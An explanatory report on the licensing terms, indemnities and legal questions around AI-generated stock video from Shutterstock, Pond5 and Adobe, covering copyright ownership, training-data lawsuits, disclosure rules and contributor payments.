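Customers may not use output to train AI systems, and they may not create output that is false or misleading or that depicts a trademark, a public figure or a famous character. They also need Pond5's written permission to publish benchmark results for the tool, even from independent tests. The claim on Pond5's product page that there are no restrictions is therefore not quite right.

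The contract contains no warranty that a clip is free of other people's rights, and it warns that other users may generate the same or similar clips. A clip may also lack copyright protection of its own. Pond5 reserves the right to distribute output to third parties "without limitation", together with the prompt. The coffee roaster therefore can't count on being the only company with its café scene, and a prompt that describes an unreleased product could reach outsiders.

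Pond5 promises not to train a generative model on the data customers submit. But the contract defines submitted data and output separately, so this promise doesn't cover the finished clips.

At least in 2024, Shutterstock offered AI images that one customer had generated to other customers as well, although enterprise customers could ask about exclusive rights. The company has not said whether it does the same with video.

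The license offers no warranty, but it does include an indemnity. Pond5 will defend the customer against a claim that "unmodified Output directly infringes" someone's copyright, trademark or other intellectual property, or violates someone's right of publicity. It will also pay direct damages and reasonable lawyers' fees. In return, the customer must report the claim promptly, cooperate, and let Pond5 control the defense and any settlement.

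The promise covers the customer and its employees, officers and directors, but not the customer's clients. Agencies may use the tool for client work, but if an agency makes the roaster's advertisement and the painter sues the roaster, the roaster has no indemnity from Pond5.

Pond5 then excludes claims that arise from any of the following:

- text, pictures or other material that the customer submitted
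- a trademark, copyright, public personality or famous character "depicted in Output"
- output that the customer knew, or should have known, was infringing
- changes to the output, or its combination with other material
- the context in which the customer uses the output
- any sound in the output
- changes the customer made to the service itself, such as fine-tuning, if they caused the infringement

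The strangest exclusion is the one for a copyright "depicted in Output". If a clip shows the painter's mural, it arguably depicts her copyrighted work, and Pond5 could refuse to pay. Nearly every copyright claim over the picture in a clip alleges that the clip shows something it shouldn't, so the exclusion, read literally, would leave very little of the indemnity for copyright. The contract doesn't settle how broadly the exclusion applies, and a court might well read it more narrowly to avoid that result, for example as covering only famous works that the customer should have recognized.

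Finally, Pond5 limits its total liability for output to $10,000 per output or claim.

### A $60,000 claim under Pond5's terms

An advertiser uses Pond5's tool to generate an eight-second café scene with quiet piano music. An editor cuts it to six seconds, warms the colors, and adds a logo and a voice-over. The advertiser runs the result as a paid advertisement. A composer then recognizes the piano tune as hers. The settlement costs $45,000 and the lawyers cost $15,000, for a total of $60,000.

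Pond5 excludes claims over any sound in the output, whether or not anyone edited the clip. It therefore owes nothing here, and the advertiser pays the whole $60,000.

The outcome is less certain if the painter makes a claim about the mural alone. Sound no longer matters, but Pond5 could still argue that it promised to cover unmodified output and the advertisement is modified. The advertiser could reply that the mural was already in the original clip, so the claim didn't arise from the cut or the warmer colors. That seems the fairer reading, since the exclusion applies to claims "arising from" a modification. Having kept the original file and the prompt would help the advertiser show that the editor didn't add the mural.

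The logo and the voice-over raise the issue of combination with other material, and the same reply applies. The issue of context is harder to dismiss. If the painter mainly complains that viewers will think she endorses the coffee, the advertisement causes the problem as much as the clip does. And if the prompt asked for a mural by this painter, Pond5 could argue that the advertiser should have known better. Even if the advertiser won all the other arguments, the exclusion for depicted copyrights would still apply.

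If the advertiser does win them all, Pond5 pays $10,000 and the advertiser pays the other $50,000, or 83% of the total. This assumes that lawyers' fees count toward the cap, which they probably do because the cap applies to Pond5's total liability. If they didn't count, Pond5 would pay the $15,000 in fees and $10,000 of the settlement, and the advertiser would still owe $35,000.

The phrase "per Output or Claim" could also cause a dispute. If the advertisement contained three generated clips and the painter sued over all three, the advertiser would argue that the cap was $30,000 because there were three outputs, while Pond5 would argue that it was $10,000 because there was one claim.

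The advertiser might also have to withdraw the advertisement and pay for a new one, and it might lose sales in the meantime. Pond5 covers direct damages from the claim, which probably leaves out most of these costs.

Pond5 would also control the defense, although most of the money at risk would be the advertiser's. Once Pond5 expects to pay its full $10,000, negotiating the settlement down from $45,000 to $30,000 would save the advertiser $15,000 and Pond5 nothing. The advertiser may take part in the case at its own expense.

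### Adobe's own model and its partners' models

Adobe runs a rival stock library, Adobe Stock. Customers there can create and edit content with Adobe's own generative model, Firefly, or with other companies' models, which Adobe calls partner models. Adobe's *AI Studio* (2026), a help page updated two days before Shutterstock's launch, shows that the company treats Firefly and partner models differently.

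Adobe labels Firefly output "Commercially safe". It says it had permission or rights to use the model's training content, and that it indemnifies the output. For partner models, it tells customers to review the model's own terms before using the output commercially. It warns that it can't verify a partner's training data or whether the output may contain other people's intellectual property. Adobe still lists both kinds of output as "Eligible for commercial use", but customers who use a partner model have to look elsewhere for protection.

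The indemnity for Firefly output is also narrower than the label suggests. Adobe's contract for Adobe Stock (Adobe, 2026) covers only output from the Firefly features on a separate list, which Adobe may update. The customer must also have spent a credit to download the output. Generative credits, which are used to make an image, and downloads under an unlimited plan do not count. Two customers could therefore make the same picture with the same Firefly tool, and only one would have an indemnity. Shutterstock now includes AI generation in its unlimited-download subscriptions, so its customers should find out whether their indemnity depends on the plan.

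Adobe's exclusions resemble Pond5's. They exclude claims that arise from modifications (even with Adobe's own software), combination with other material, or the context of use. If the customer starts from a picture, Adobe won't pay when the picture alone would have led to the claim. The most important difference is that Adobe has no general exclusion for audio and covers the audiovisual content that the Firefly feature displays or plays. Adobe's terms might therefore cover the composer's claim, if the output qualified and the advertiser had used it without edits. Even then, the cap would leave the advertiser with $50,000 to pay.

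| Terms | Warranty | Sound | Edits | Liability cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock, ordinary stock video (2024 copy) | Yes, if unaltered | Excluded | Losses from edits excluded | $10,000 |
| Pond5, AI video | None | Excluded | Claims from edits excluded | $10,000 per output or claim |
| Adobe, eligible Firefly output | None in the Stock terms | No general exclusion | Claims from edits excluded | $10,000 per output or claim |
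| Adobe, partner models | See the model's terms | See the model's terms | See the model's terms | See the model's terms |
| Shutterstock, AI video | No terms found | No terms found | No terms found | No terms found |

The Google and Runway models in Shutterstock's generator would count as partner models under Adobe's definition. Shutterstock could still offer an indemnity for their output. Pond5 indemnifies output from Google's Veo, which it didn't train either, and limits its risk with exclusions and a cap. Shutterstock could set similar limits, or it could accept more risk for clips that a reviewer has approved. It has not disclosed whether Google or Runway would reimburse it for a claim.

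### The case for limited cover

A platform may earn only a few dollars from a clip, while a copyright dispute can cost tens of thousands. If every clip came with unlimited cover, the platform would have to raise prices for everyone or stop serving customers who take risks. A cap on cover lets it keep prices low and leaves expensive risks to the businesses that choose to run large campaigns.

There is also a good argument for many of the exclusions. Pond5 supplied the café scene, but it never saw the logo, the voice-over or the finished advertisement. If it had to pay for whatever customers did later, careful customers would end up paying for careless ones. The exclusion for prompts and uploads serves a similar purpose. Without it, someone could upload a film still, ask for a copy and leave Pond5 to pay for any resulting claim.

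This argument is weaker for sound. Pond5's tool generates the music, and the customer can't know which recordings the model learned from or which songs the result resembles. The customer can refuse to use the sound, but can't check it any better than Pond5 can. Pond5 may exclude sound because music claims are hard to predict, which is understandable, but it advertises the feature without mentioning the exclusion on the same page.

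Even limited cover has some value. Many disputes begin with a letter that demands a modest payment, and $10,000 may be enough to pay a lawyer and settle. A marketing department may also find it easier to get its own lawyers to approve a clip if the seller has promised to share some of the risk. Katherine Gardner, a partner at the law firm Gunderson Dettmer, told Digiday in 2023 that more reassurance about licensing would "reduce a lot of friction when making these deals".

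Shutterstock's record suggests that large payouts are rare. In the *Commitments and Contingencies* note of its annual report for 2025, the company reported no material payments on customer indemnification claims that year, and it reported the same for the second quarter of 2026. Both statements cover payments before any insurance recoveries, so insurance doesn't explain the result.

The record is still hard to interpret. Claims may be rare because Shutterstock checks its library well, or the exclusions may defeat most of them. Shutterstock could also pay many claims without the total being "material". If it paid the standard $10,000 to 100 customers in one quarter, the total would be $1 million, less than half a percent of its $221.8 million revenue for the second quarter, and it might reasonably consider that immaterial. Most of the record also concerns ordinary stock, and the video generator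 had been available for only 11 weeks at the end of the period covered by the latest figures.

Shutterstock says in its quarterly report that it gives some customers more cover than the standard limit, including unlimited indemnification, and that it believes its insurance is adequate. It doesn't say how many customers have such contracts or whether the contracts cover AI video. A large advertiser can probably negotiate a higher limit and cover for generated sound and edited clips. A small business that buys a subscription online usually has to accept the standard terms, and a $50,000 shortfall would hurt it far more.

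## Which legal questions does the license leave open?

A coffee roaster that licenses an AI-made clip for an advertisement can agree with the platform on who pays if a painter sues. The law determines whether the painter has a case, whether the roaster owns the clip, and whether the advertisement has to tell viewers that AI made the pictures. Courts are still working out much of that law.

### Can the customer own the clip?

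Ownership matters when a competitor wants to use the clip. If the roaster holds the copyright in its café scene, it can demand that the competitor stop using a copy, but if nobody does, the competitor can download the scene and put its own logo at the end. A platform can give up its own claim to a clip, as Pond5 does, but that doesn't create a copyright for the customer.

In the United States, a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler challenged this rule with a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", which his "Creativity Machine" had made on its own. The Copyright Office refused to register it, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026.

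The appeals court's rule therefore stands, but the Supreme Court has not endorsed it. The justices could still take up human authorship in a later case, as Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) points out. Thaler's case was also unusually easy, because he didn't claim that a person had contributed to the picture in the traditional way. Most advertisers do contribute something, and his case doesn't show how much they must contribute to get a copyright.

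The best guide to whether an AI-made clip can have copyright protection is a report the Copyright Office published in January 2025. AI output can be protected only where a person "has determined sufficient expressive elements", according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025). Protection therefore depends on how the customer made the clip. Courts don't have to follow the report, but a business generally has to register an American work with the Office before it can sue over a copy, so the Office's view has practical force.

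If the roaster uses only a prompt to generate an eight-second clip of a barista pouring milk in a quiet café, the roaster almost certainly has no copyright in it. The Copyright Office concluded that "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025).

The Office tested this with a prompt for a picture of a cat. The result included what the prompt specified, but the system also determined the cat's breed, coloring, pose and expression, and added a stray human hand, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report*. A video prompt leaves even more to the model. The roaster's prompt doesn't specify visible details such as the barista's face, the shape of the cup or the way the milk falls.

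The roaster wrote thirty prompts and threw away twenty-nine clips, but the Office rejected the argument that this kind of effort amounts to authorship. Its reasoning seems sound for most cases, since the model determined what each clip showed and the user only picked the best one. A street photographer also depends on luck and keeps one frame in a hundred, but chooses where to stand, which lens to use and when to press the button. A video tool that let users set the camera path and place each object would give them more of that control, and the Office limited its conclusion to "current generally available technology".

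The roaster has a better claim to a clip animated from its own photograph. Its employee took the photograph, so the roaster normally owns the copyright, and the Office accepts that protection can extend to human-made work that remains perceptible in the output. The roaster could object if a competitor copied the arrangement of counter, cup and window, but probably not if the competitor copied only the steam and the movement of the barista's arm, which the model added.

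The claim also depends on the camera movement. If the camera turns away from what the photograph showed, the last few seconds may contain nothing the roaster can claim.

A customer who starts from a library picture has a weaker copyright claim, because the human work perceptible in the video usually belongs to the contributor who took the photograph. The customer has permission to use the photograph but does not own the copyright in it.

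Suppose an editor picks three generated clips, cuts them to a rhythm and adds captions and a voice-over. LexBlog's account of the report lists creative arrangement or modification of AI material as one of three routes to protection, along with human-made elements in the output and the use of AI as an assistive tool. The roaster would own the selection and order of the clips. It would also own the script and the recorded voice, provided people made them and its contracts transfer the rights.

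A competitor who copied the whole advertisement would therefore infringe, but one who copied only a single clip probably wouldn't. Keeping the original photograph, the editing file and the raw clips would help the roaster prove which parts are its own.

This gap may hardly matter for a two-week promotion, but it matters much more for a cartoon mascot that the roaster wants to use for ten years. Trademark law can protect a mascot as a sign of the business, though it won't stop every use of the original footage.

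In Britain, by contrast, the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects certain computer-generated works that have no human author, and it treats the person who made "the arrangements necessary" for the work as the author. That rule covers literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works, so it could apply to a generated still picture or tune. The Act's separate protection for films applies more directly to video. It doesn't require originality, and it counts the producer, again defined as the person who made the necessary arrangements, as an author.

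A clip made from a prompt alone therefore has a better chance of protection in Britain than in the United States. But it isn't clear who made the arrangements, since the roaster wrote the prompt, Shutterstock ran the service, and Google or Runway built the model. The British government has also consulted on abolishing the rule for computer-generated works.

### Where the models' training videos came from

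A generator can lead to two different copyright claims. One is about training, because the developer copies works when it collects them and trains a model on them. The other is about output, because the model may return a clip that resembles somebody's work. The roaster took no part in the training, but it published the clip. A judge could find the training lawful and a particular clip infringing, or the reverse.

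Runway has licensed material from Shutterstock, but YouTube creators allege that it also took their videos without asking. In *Gardner v. Runway* (2026), a proposed class action filed in California on February 23, the video maker David Vance Gardner claims that Runway scraped YouTube (collected files automatically and in bulk) to train Gen-3, a model it released in 2024. The complaint cites press reports in which a former employee described automated download tools and software for avoiding detection. It also cites a report that companies including Runway had together taken 15 million videos.

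These are allegations, and most come from journalists' work rather than Gardner's own evidence. They also concern Gen-3. Runway may have trained Gen-4.5 on some of the same videos, but the complaint doesn't establish that.

Gardner also relies on a YouTube setting, off by default, that lets creators allow outside companies to train on their videos. But YouTube introduced it in December 2024, months after Gen-3 came out, so it isn't evidence of what creators had chosen when Runway allegedly collected the videos. Gardner's stronger argument is that YouTube's terms of service prohibit automated access and downloading without permission.

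Gardner sued under a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) that forbids bypassing technical barriers that control access to copyrighted works, rather than for ordinary copyright infringement. This approach helps creators because it focuses on how Runway got the videos, so Runway can't win simply by showing that training is a lawful use. It can also lead to large damages. The Act provides for $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention, and Gardner argues that every extraction counts separately. If a court counted one act for each of a million videos, the minimum would be $200 million.

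The main dispute is whether YouTube's barriers control access at all. Anyone can watch most YouTube videos for free, so a developer can argue that the barriers only stop people from saving a copy. This matters because the DMCA prohibits the act of bypassing an access control, but not the act of bypassing a copy control. Gardner answers that YouTube gives viewers a stream and never gives them access to the underlying file.

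Developers have had one useful ruling. In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's DMCA claim against OpenAI for ignoring robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors should avoid. He held that robots.txt does not control access, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (2025). A visitor can ignore the file without getting past any technical obstacle. YouTube's barriers do present such an obstacle, if Gardner describes them correctly.

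Several judges have since let the YouTube cases go ahead. By early November 2026, a New York federal judge had refused to dismiss a proposed class action against Runway over scraped YouTube videos (Law360, *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*). In October, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that ByteDance must face a similar suit over models including MagicVideo (MediaPost, *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping*, 2026). Snap lost a motion to dismiss in August (MediaPost, *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle*, 2026).

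At this stage, a judge assumes the factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. The creators still have to prove that a particular company took particular videos. Amazon, which faces a similar suit over its Nova Reel model, argues that its accusers haven't linked it to the datasets they cite and calls their claims "entirely speculative", according to Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*.

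Google's position is different because it owns YouTube. It told CNBC in June 2025 that it trains its AI models on a subset of YouTube videos, and CNBC reported that these models include Veo 3. Google didn't have to bypass YouTube's protections to get the videos, and uploaders give YouTube a license to use them. Creators can still dispute whether that license extends to training a video generator. The license also can't cover material that the uploader had no right to license, such as a pop song or film scene in the background.

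### Is training on copyrighted work legal?

Under US law, the answer mostly depends on fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. A judge weighs four factors, none of which decides the case alone: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original.

In late October 2026, Runway and the image-model company Midjourney asked to file a 35-page brief supporting OpenAI and Microsoft, which authors and news publishers are suing. Runway and Midjourney argue that generative AI encourages human creativity and that the public benefits of training weigh strongly in favor of fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026). A group of copyright law professors and a group of AI start-ups supported the authors and publishers. Judge Stein,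 who is also hearing this case, had not ruled.

Both sides can cite earlier rulings. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books Anthropic had bought was fair use (Wallis, 2025). Anthropic had also downloaded books from pirate libraries, and it later paid authors $1.5 billion to settle. A developer can therefore win the argument about training and still pay heavily for how it got the works, though the settlement doesn't establish a rule for other companies.

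A different court rejected fair use in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross had used Westlaw's summaries of legal points to train a search tool for lawyers, as Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not* explains. Ross's tool competed with Westlaw and didn't generate text, so the case is an imperfect guide to how courts would treat Veo or Gen-4.5. An appeal was still pending in mid-2026.

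The effect on the market may be the most difficult fair use factor for developers of video generators. A generated clip of rising dough can directly replace a stock clip of the same subject, whereas a chatbot's answer rarely competes with a novel for a sale. Copyright owners can also point out that developers already pay for training licenses, including Runway in its agreement with Shutterstock, so owners lose a fee when training is unlicensed. Developers call this reasoning circular, because nobody owes a license fee for a use that the law allows. They also argue that a model learns general patterns that no filmmaker owns, such as how dough moves.

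There appears to be no final US ruling on fair use for a commercial image or video generator. Two pending cases concern Stable Diffusion, an image model. In April 2026, Judge Trina Thompson let most of Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the model's developer, proceed, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Getty Images Stability AI Ruling 2026* (2026). In Britain, the High Court held in November 2025 that the model itself was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because it didn't store them. Getty had dropped its claim about training during the trial, so the court didn't decide whether the training was lawful.

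In the other US case, EVOX Productions is suing Stability AI, Runway and others over about 104,000 photographs of cars. Stability argues that the training was fair use and that EVOX sued too late. Runway makes similar arguments and adds that it didn't train the model, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). The court has scheduled a hearing for January 11, 2027.

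If Runway or Google lost a training case, the roaster's finished clip would not automatically become illegal. The provider would more likely pay damages, raise prices or withdraw the model. A company halfway through a campaign could then be unable to make another clip in the same style. The roaster's own legal risk depends mainly on what its clip looks like.

### What if a clip resembles someone's work?

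In the US, the painter doesn't need to show that the roaster meant to copy her mural. An honest mistake is no defense to copyright infringement, although it can reduce the damages. She does have to prove that somebody copied protected parts of her work, rather than painting or generating something similar by chance.

In an ordinary case, the roaster could answer that it had never seen the mural. With a generated clip, if photographs of the mural were in the model's training data, the painter could still use them as evidence of copying. Courts haven't settled how far that argument goes, which is one reason for a customer to care about training data it had no part in collecting.

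The similarity has to be in expression, the particular way an artist carried out an idea. Anyone may film a café with warm light and a white cup. In the EVOX case, Stability argues that the white backgrounds, camera height and lighting in the car photographs are only a "look", which copyright doesn't protect. If that argument succeeds, it would help advertisers who ask for a general style, but not one whose clip reproduced a distinctive mural.

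The lawsuit that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. have brought against Midjourney is the most likely to clarify the law on AI output. Tushnet (2026) explains in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* that the studios object both to the use of their characters in training and to the images and videos that subscribers receive. They illustrate the claim with side-by-side pictures of Yoda and Midjourney's version. Midjourney replied in August 2025 that fair use covers its training.

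Midjourney also says it isn't responsible for what its users make. In July 2026 it asked for judgment on the claims of contributory infringement, or helping someone else infringe. It argued that a service isn't liable just because some customers misuse it, and that it had not encouraged them to do so, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). It relied on a March 2026 Supreme Court decision that limited internet providers' liability. The studios answered that the decision still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

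This defense should worry advertisers. Stability makes a similar argument in the EVOX case, that users generate the outputs. The more such arguments succeed, the more likely an owner is to pursue the business that wrote the prompt and published the result. A roaster is also easier to find than an anonymous hobbyist, and it used the clip to make money.

Another defense is that a generated image may only be a draft. In Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, the lawyer Randall McCarthy says people aren't guilty of infringement "before you're done painting". That could protect a designer who generates something dubious and then changes it, but it does little for a finished advertisement.

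Midjourney and the studios are still fighting over evidence. In June 2026, a judge refused to let Midjourney see the prompts that the studios had tried without getting the material in their complaint. Those prompts could have shown how hard it was for the studios to produce a copy. If a character appears only when someone asks for it by name, an advertiser who requests a generic café faces less risk than if the character can appear without being requested.

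On September 29, a magistrate judge approved a procedure for Midjourney to copy all the image and video data behind versions 4 through 8 of its models into storage that the studios' lawyers control, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). Access to this data could establish what one major generator was trained on, but it won't show what Veo or Gen-4.5 was trained on.

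### Does the advertisement need a label?

Whether an advertiser must disclose that a video is AI-made depends on where the advertisement runs and what it shows. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide a generator to mark its videos in a form that software can detect. Companies that use the generator must tell viewers when a clip is a "deep fake", which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

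A realistic video based on a photograph of a real café fits this definition fairly well, especially if it shows the barista doing something that never happened. A video of an invented café is harder to classify because it resembles existing cafés in general but no particular one, and the Act is unclear on whether a general resemblance is enough. A video of a talking coffee bean needs no such disclosure because nobody would believe it was real.

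Viewers must receive the information clearly, no later than when they first see the content. The Act allows a less intrusive notice for evidently artistic or creative work, and an advertiser might try to rely on this for a stylized film. The Act also covers providers and users outside the EU whose output is used there, so making a clip in the United States doesn't by itself exempt an American company. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

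The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the start date for Article 50. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2, 2027 to add the machine-readable marks. Shutterstock launched its tool in April 2026, so it would belong to that group, but its exact deadline depends on the final amendment. The Commission did not propose delaying the advertiser's duty to disclose deep fakes.

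A narrower New York rule, in effect since June 9, 2026, requires anyone who produces or creates an advertisement to disclose conspicuously any "synthetic performer" they know it contains. The term covers a computer-made figure that gives the impression of a human performer but isn't recognizable as any real one. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

The barista in a clip made from a prompt would normally count as a synthetic performer, while the empty café would not. If the roaster animates a photograph of a recognizable employee, the definition doesn't seem to fit, because viewers could identify a real person. The roaster would then need to consider that employee's consent. New York also exempts audio advertisements and some advertisements for films, games and similar works, but a coffee commercial would not qualify for the latter exemption just because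 it tells a story.

### Watermarks and signed records

One of the two main kinds of machine-readable mark is the embedded watermark, such as Google's SynthID. The provider hides a pattern in the video and can detect it later with its own software. Because the pattern is part of the picture, it can survive some cropping, compression and color changes. Heavy editing may weaken it, and people can't read it without the right detector.

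The other method attaches a record to the file, as Runway does with its C2PA metadata. The record can also list later changes to the video. The software that writes the record computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and signs the record with a private digital key. Anyone with suitable software can then use the hash to detect changes to the video and the signature to detect changes to the record.

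A signed record can carry much more information than a watermark, but it is easier to lose. An editing program may save a new file without it, and a website may strip it out during an upload, so a missing record is not evidence that a camera made the video. A valid record is only as trustworthy as whoever signed it, and it doesn't prove that the clip is free of other people's rights.

When Shutterstock joined the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative in July 2023, it said it "intends to integrate" C2PA into its AI tools, including the image generator, and described records of each asset's creation, authorship and edit history (Shutterstock, 2023). That announcement came almost three years before the video generator went on sale, so it doesn't establish that the generator's clips carry C2PA records today. A SynthID watermark from Google would probably survive an ordinary download, because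 removing it would require changing the picture. Runway's record could be lost if Shutterstock converts the file without copying the record over.

A customer could check by opening a downloaded clip in a C2PA viewer before and after editing it. Neither mark would meet New York's requirement, because people watching the advertisement can't see them, so the roaster would still need to add a visible notice.

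## Are the people whose work is used paid?

A contributor's photograph can be used for an AI-generated clip in three ways. An AI developer may have licensed it to train a model, a customer may have chosen it as the clip's first frame, or a model trained on it may have generated the clip from text alone. Shutterstock has promised to pay contributors for all three uses, but it made most of those promises when it sold AI images but not AI video. Only the promise about training clearly covers video.

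### How the Contributor Fund works

When Shutterstock licenses part of its library to an AI developer, it pays contributors through the Contributor Fund. Contributors receive an average of 20% of the revenue from these deals, according to Shutterstock's help page on data licensing, last updated in October 2024. Each contributor's share depends on how much of their content and metadata (descriptions and keywords) is in the datasets the developer bought, not on how much a particular work improved the model, which would be very hard to measure.

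If a developer paid $10 million for a dataset of 50 million files, contributors would share $2 million. That is 4 cents per file if every file counts equally, so a videographer with 500 clips in the dataset would get $20. Shutterstock doesn't say whether a video counts for more than a photograph, although a video usually costs more to make and contains hundreds of frames.

The datasets can include photographs, illustrations, video, 3D models and music, but not Shutterstock's premium video collection, Select. Since June 2023 Shutterstock has also accepted some works for data licensing alone, so a contributor can earn something from a clip that the company wouldn't sell as stock. The developer may use the files only for training and can't put them in an advertisement.

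Shutterstock has become vaguer about when it pays. It first promised payments every six months, according to Freethink's *Shutterstock will sell AI images*. In 2023 Jeff Cunning, then its vice president of product, told VentureBeat that the company had switched to quarterly payments. The 2024 help page says only that Shutterstock distributes the money "periodically", once enough has built up. Its 3D marketplace still gives a range of three to six months in TurboSquid's *What are Shutterstock datasets / data deals?*

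Contributors have been able to opt out since January 2023, and Shutterstock announced on its help page that images and video would have separate settings from August 2024. Opting out applies only to future datasets. Shutterstock launched its dataset business in 2021, so some developers received works before the owners could opt out. A developer can't easily remove a work's influence from a trained model.

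Some contributors also worry that opting out will hurt their ordinary sales. In a letter published by Britain's competition regulator, the CMA (*Response to Invitation to Comment on Remedies (Rule 12)*, 2026), a contributor of more than 16 years describes a lasting fall in downloads after opting out in 2020. The contributor doesn't claim that opting out caused the fall, since the pandemic and a new royalty system arrived the same year. The date is also odd, because Shutterstock says it added the opt-out setting in 2023.

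### What the Fund has paid

Shutterstock doesn't appear to have published the Fund's total payments. Cunning said in 2023 that the company had not shared the figure.

The best-known estimate comes from the stock photographer Robert Kneschke, who asked 58 other photographers what they had received in May 2023. The median payment was $0.0069 per portfolio image, according to PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023). At that rate, the median portfolio of 2,112 images would earn about $15 for half a year. The highest rate was $0.0378 per image, which earned a photographer with 1,480 images about $56.

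Kneschke multiplied the median by the 615 million images in the library and got $4.24 million. This total is much less reliable than the individual payments because it depends on a few dozen photographers being typical of everyone and on each image earning the median amount. Using the survey's average of $0.0078 would give $4.8 million. Shutterstock didn't respond when PetaPixel asked it to confirm the numbers.

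Victoria Sergeeva, who has about 16,960 works on Shutterstock, reported a single Fund payment of $5.35 in October 2025, in a letter included in the CMA's *Contributor responses to the Interim Report* (2026). At Kneschke's earlier median rate, a portfolio of that size would have earned about $117. In September 2025, Adobe paid her a $286.70 bonus for using her work to train its Firefly models. She doesn't say how many works she has with Adobe or how many of her works were in Shutterstock's datasets, so the two payments don't show which company pays more per work.

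Sergeeva also complained that she couldn't see how Shutterstock had calculated the payment. Shutterstock shows contributors a total but not which works it covers. It says it keeps an internal database of every asset in every dataset, so it could presumably tell contributors which of their works it had licensed.

Small payments can be defended on the grounds that one photograph contributes very little to a model trained on hundreds of millions, and the contributor can still sell it as stock. But the model may compete with that photograph for years, while the contributor gets a share of one contract. Kneschke thought two-thirds of a cent per image twice a year was not fair compensation. Future payments will also depend on new deals, and Shutterstock reported that revenue from the division that includes data licensing fell 47% in the first quarter of 2026.

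### Runway, Lightricks and Google

Runway has licensed Shutterstock's images and video since early 2024. It may keep buying data, because Shutterstock's staff said in Runway's customer story that models like Runway's need a continuous supply of new content. Runway now also supplies models to Shutterstock, which presumably pays Runway when customers use them.

Contributors have a documented claim to a share of what Runway pays for data. If Runway paid partly by giving Shutterstock cheaper access to its models, there would be less cash to share. There is no evidence that it did, but neither company has published the terms.

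Shutterstock also sells a "research license", which lets a developer experiment with its data before paying for a full commercial license. The first buyer, in 2024, was Lightricks, an Israeli company that makes creative apps. It wanted high-definition and 4K footage to train its video model, LTX Video. Shutterstock described the license as a cheaper way to start. If contributors get their usual percentage, they would receive less from it, at least until the developer buys the full license.

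The December 2024 announcement didn't give the price or the contributors' share. In *Shutterstock creates first-ever ‘AI research license’*, Lightricks presents the arrangement as "ensuring that creators are fairly compensated". Lightricks was the buyer, so its assurance means little without figures. LTX Video is open source, so other people can download and run it, and contributors would probably earn nothing from the resulting clips.

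Whether Google trained Veo on Shutterstock's library is not public. When Shutterstock (2026) expanded its training datasets in March, it named OpenAI, Runway, Black Forest Labs and ElevenLabs among the companies it supports, but not Google. Those names were examples, so the omission doesn't rule out a deal with Google. Even a confirmed deal wouldn't show that Google used the material for Veo, because Google trains many models and doesn't list Veo's sources.

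### When a customer animates a library photograph

When a customer licenses a photograph in the ordinary way, the contributor earns a percentage of the price. Shutterstock's *Contributor Earnings Structure FAQ* gives the example of a $49 monthly plan for ten images. Shutterstock values each image at $4.90, even if the customer doesn't download all ten. The contributor earns 15% to 40% of that, depending on their sales that year, which comes to between 74 cents and $1.96 per download. Every contributor's percentage resets to 15% on January 1.

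In its April 2024 FAQ, Shutterstock applied the same system to photographs that customers edit with AI. If a customer uses AI to widen a café photograph before downloading it, the photographer gets the entire royalty and the Fund gets nothing, because, Shutterstock said, the result is "largely based on the original image". Shutterstock repeated this promise in June 2026 using the word "content", which is broad enough to include video.

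It is less clear that animating a photograph counts as editing it. In the café clip, the model generated every frame after the first, but the photograph determined the room, the barista and the cup. The FAQ's reasoning would favor the photographer if the camera stayed close to the original view, but much less so if a customer used the photograph only as a loose color reference.

Shutterstock could avoid this problem by requiring customers to license a photograph before they animate it. The photographer would then earn an ordinary royalty regardless of what the model added. In April, Shutterstock invited customers to build clips on its library but didn't say whether they need such a license. It also didn't say whether any royalty would come from the price of the photograph or the price of the clip.

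For subscriptions with unlimited downloads, half of each subscriber's net payment goes to the contributors whose works that subscriber downloaded during the month, according to Shutterstock's *Unlimited Downloads Subscription Contributor FAQ*. If the net payment is $30 and the subscriber downloads only the café photograph, its photographer gets $15. If the subscriber downloads 30 works of equal value, contributors get 50 cents per work.

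The FAQ describes a pilot for invited contributors, and Shutterstock may have changed the rules before it opened unlimited plans to customers worldwide in July 2026. Those plans now include AI credits. The FAQ doesn't explain who gets the contributors' half in a month when a subscriber generates clips but downloads nothing from the library. It also doesn't say whether Shutterstock deducts the cost of running the models before calculating the net payment.

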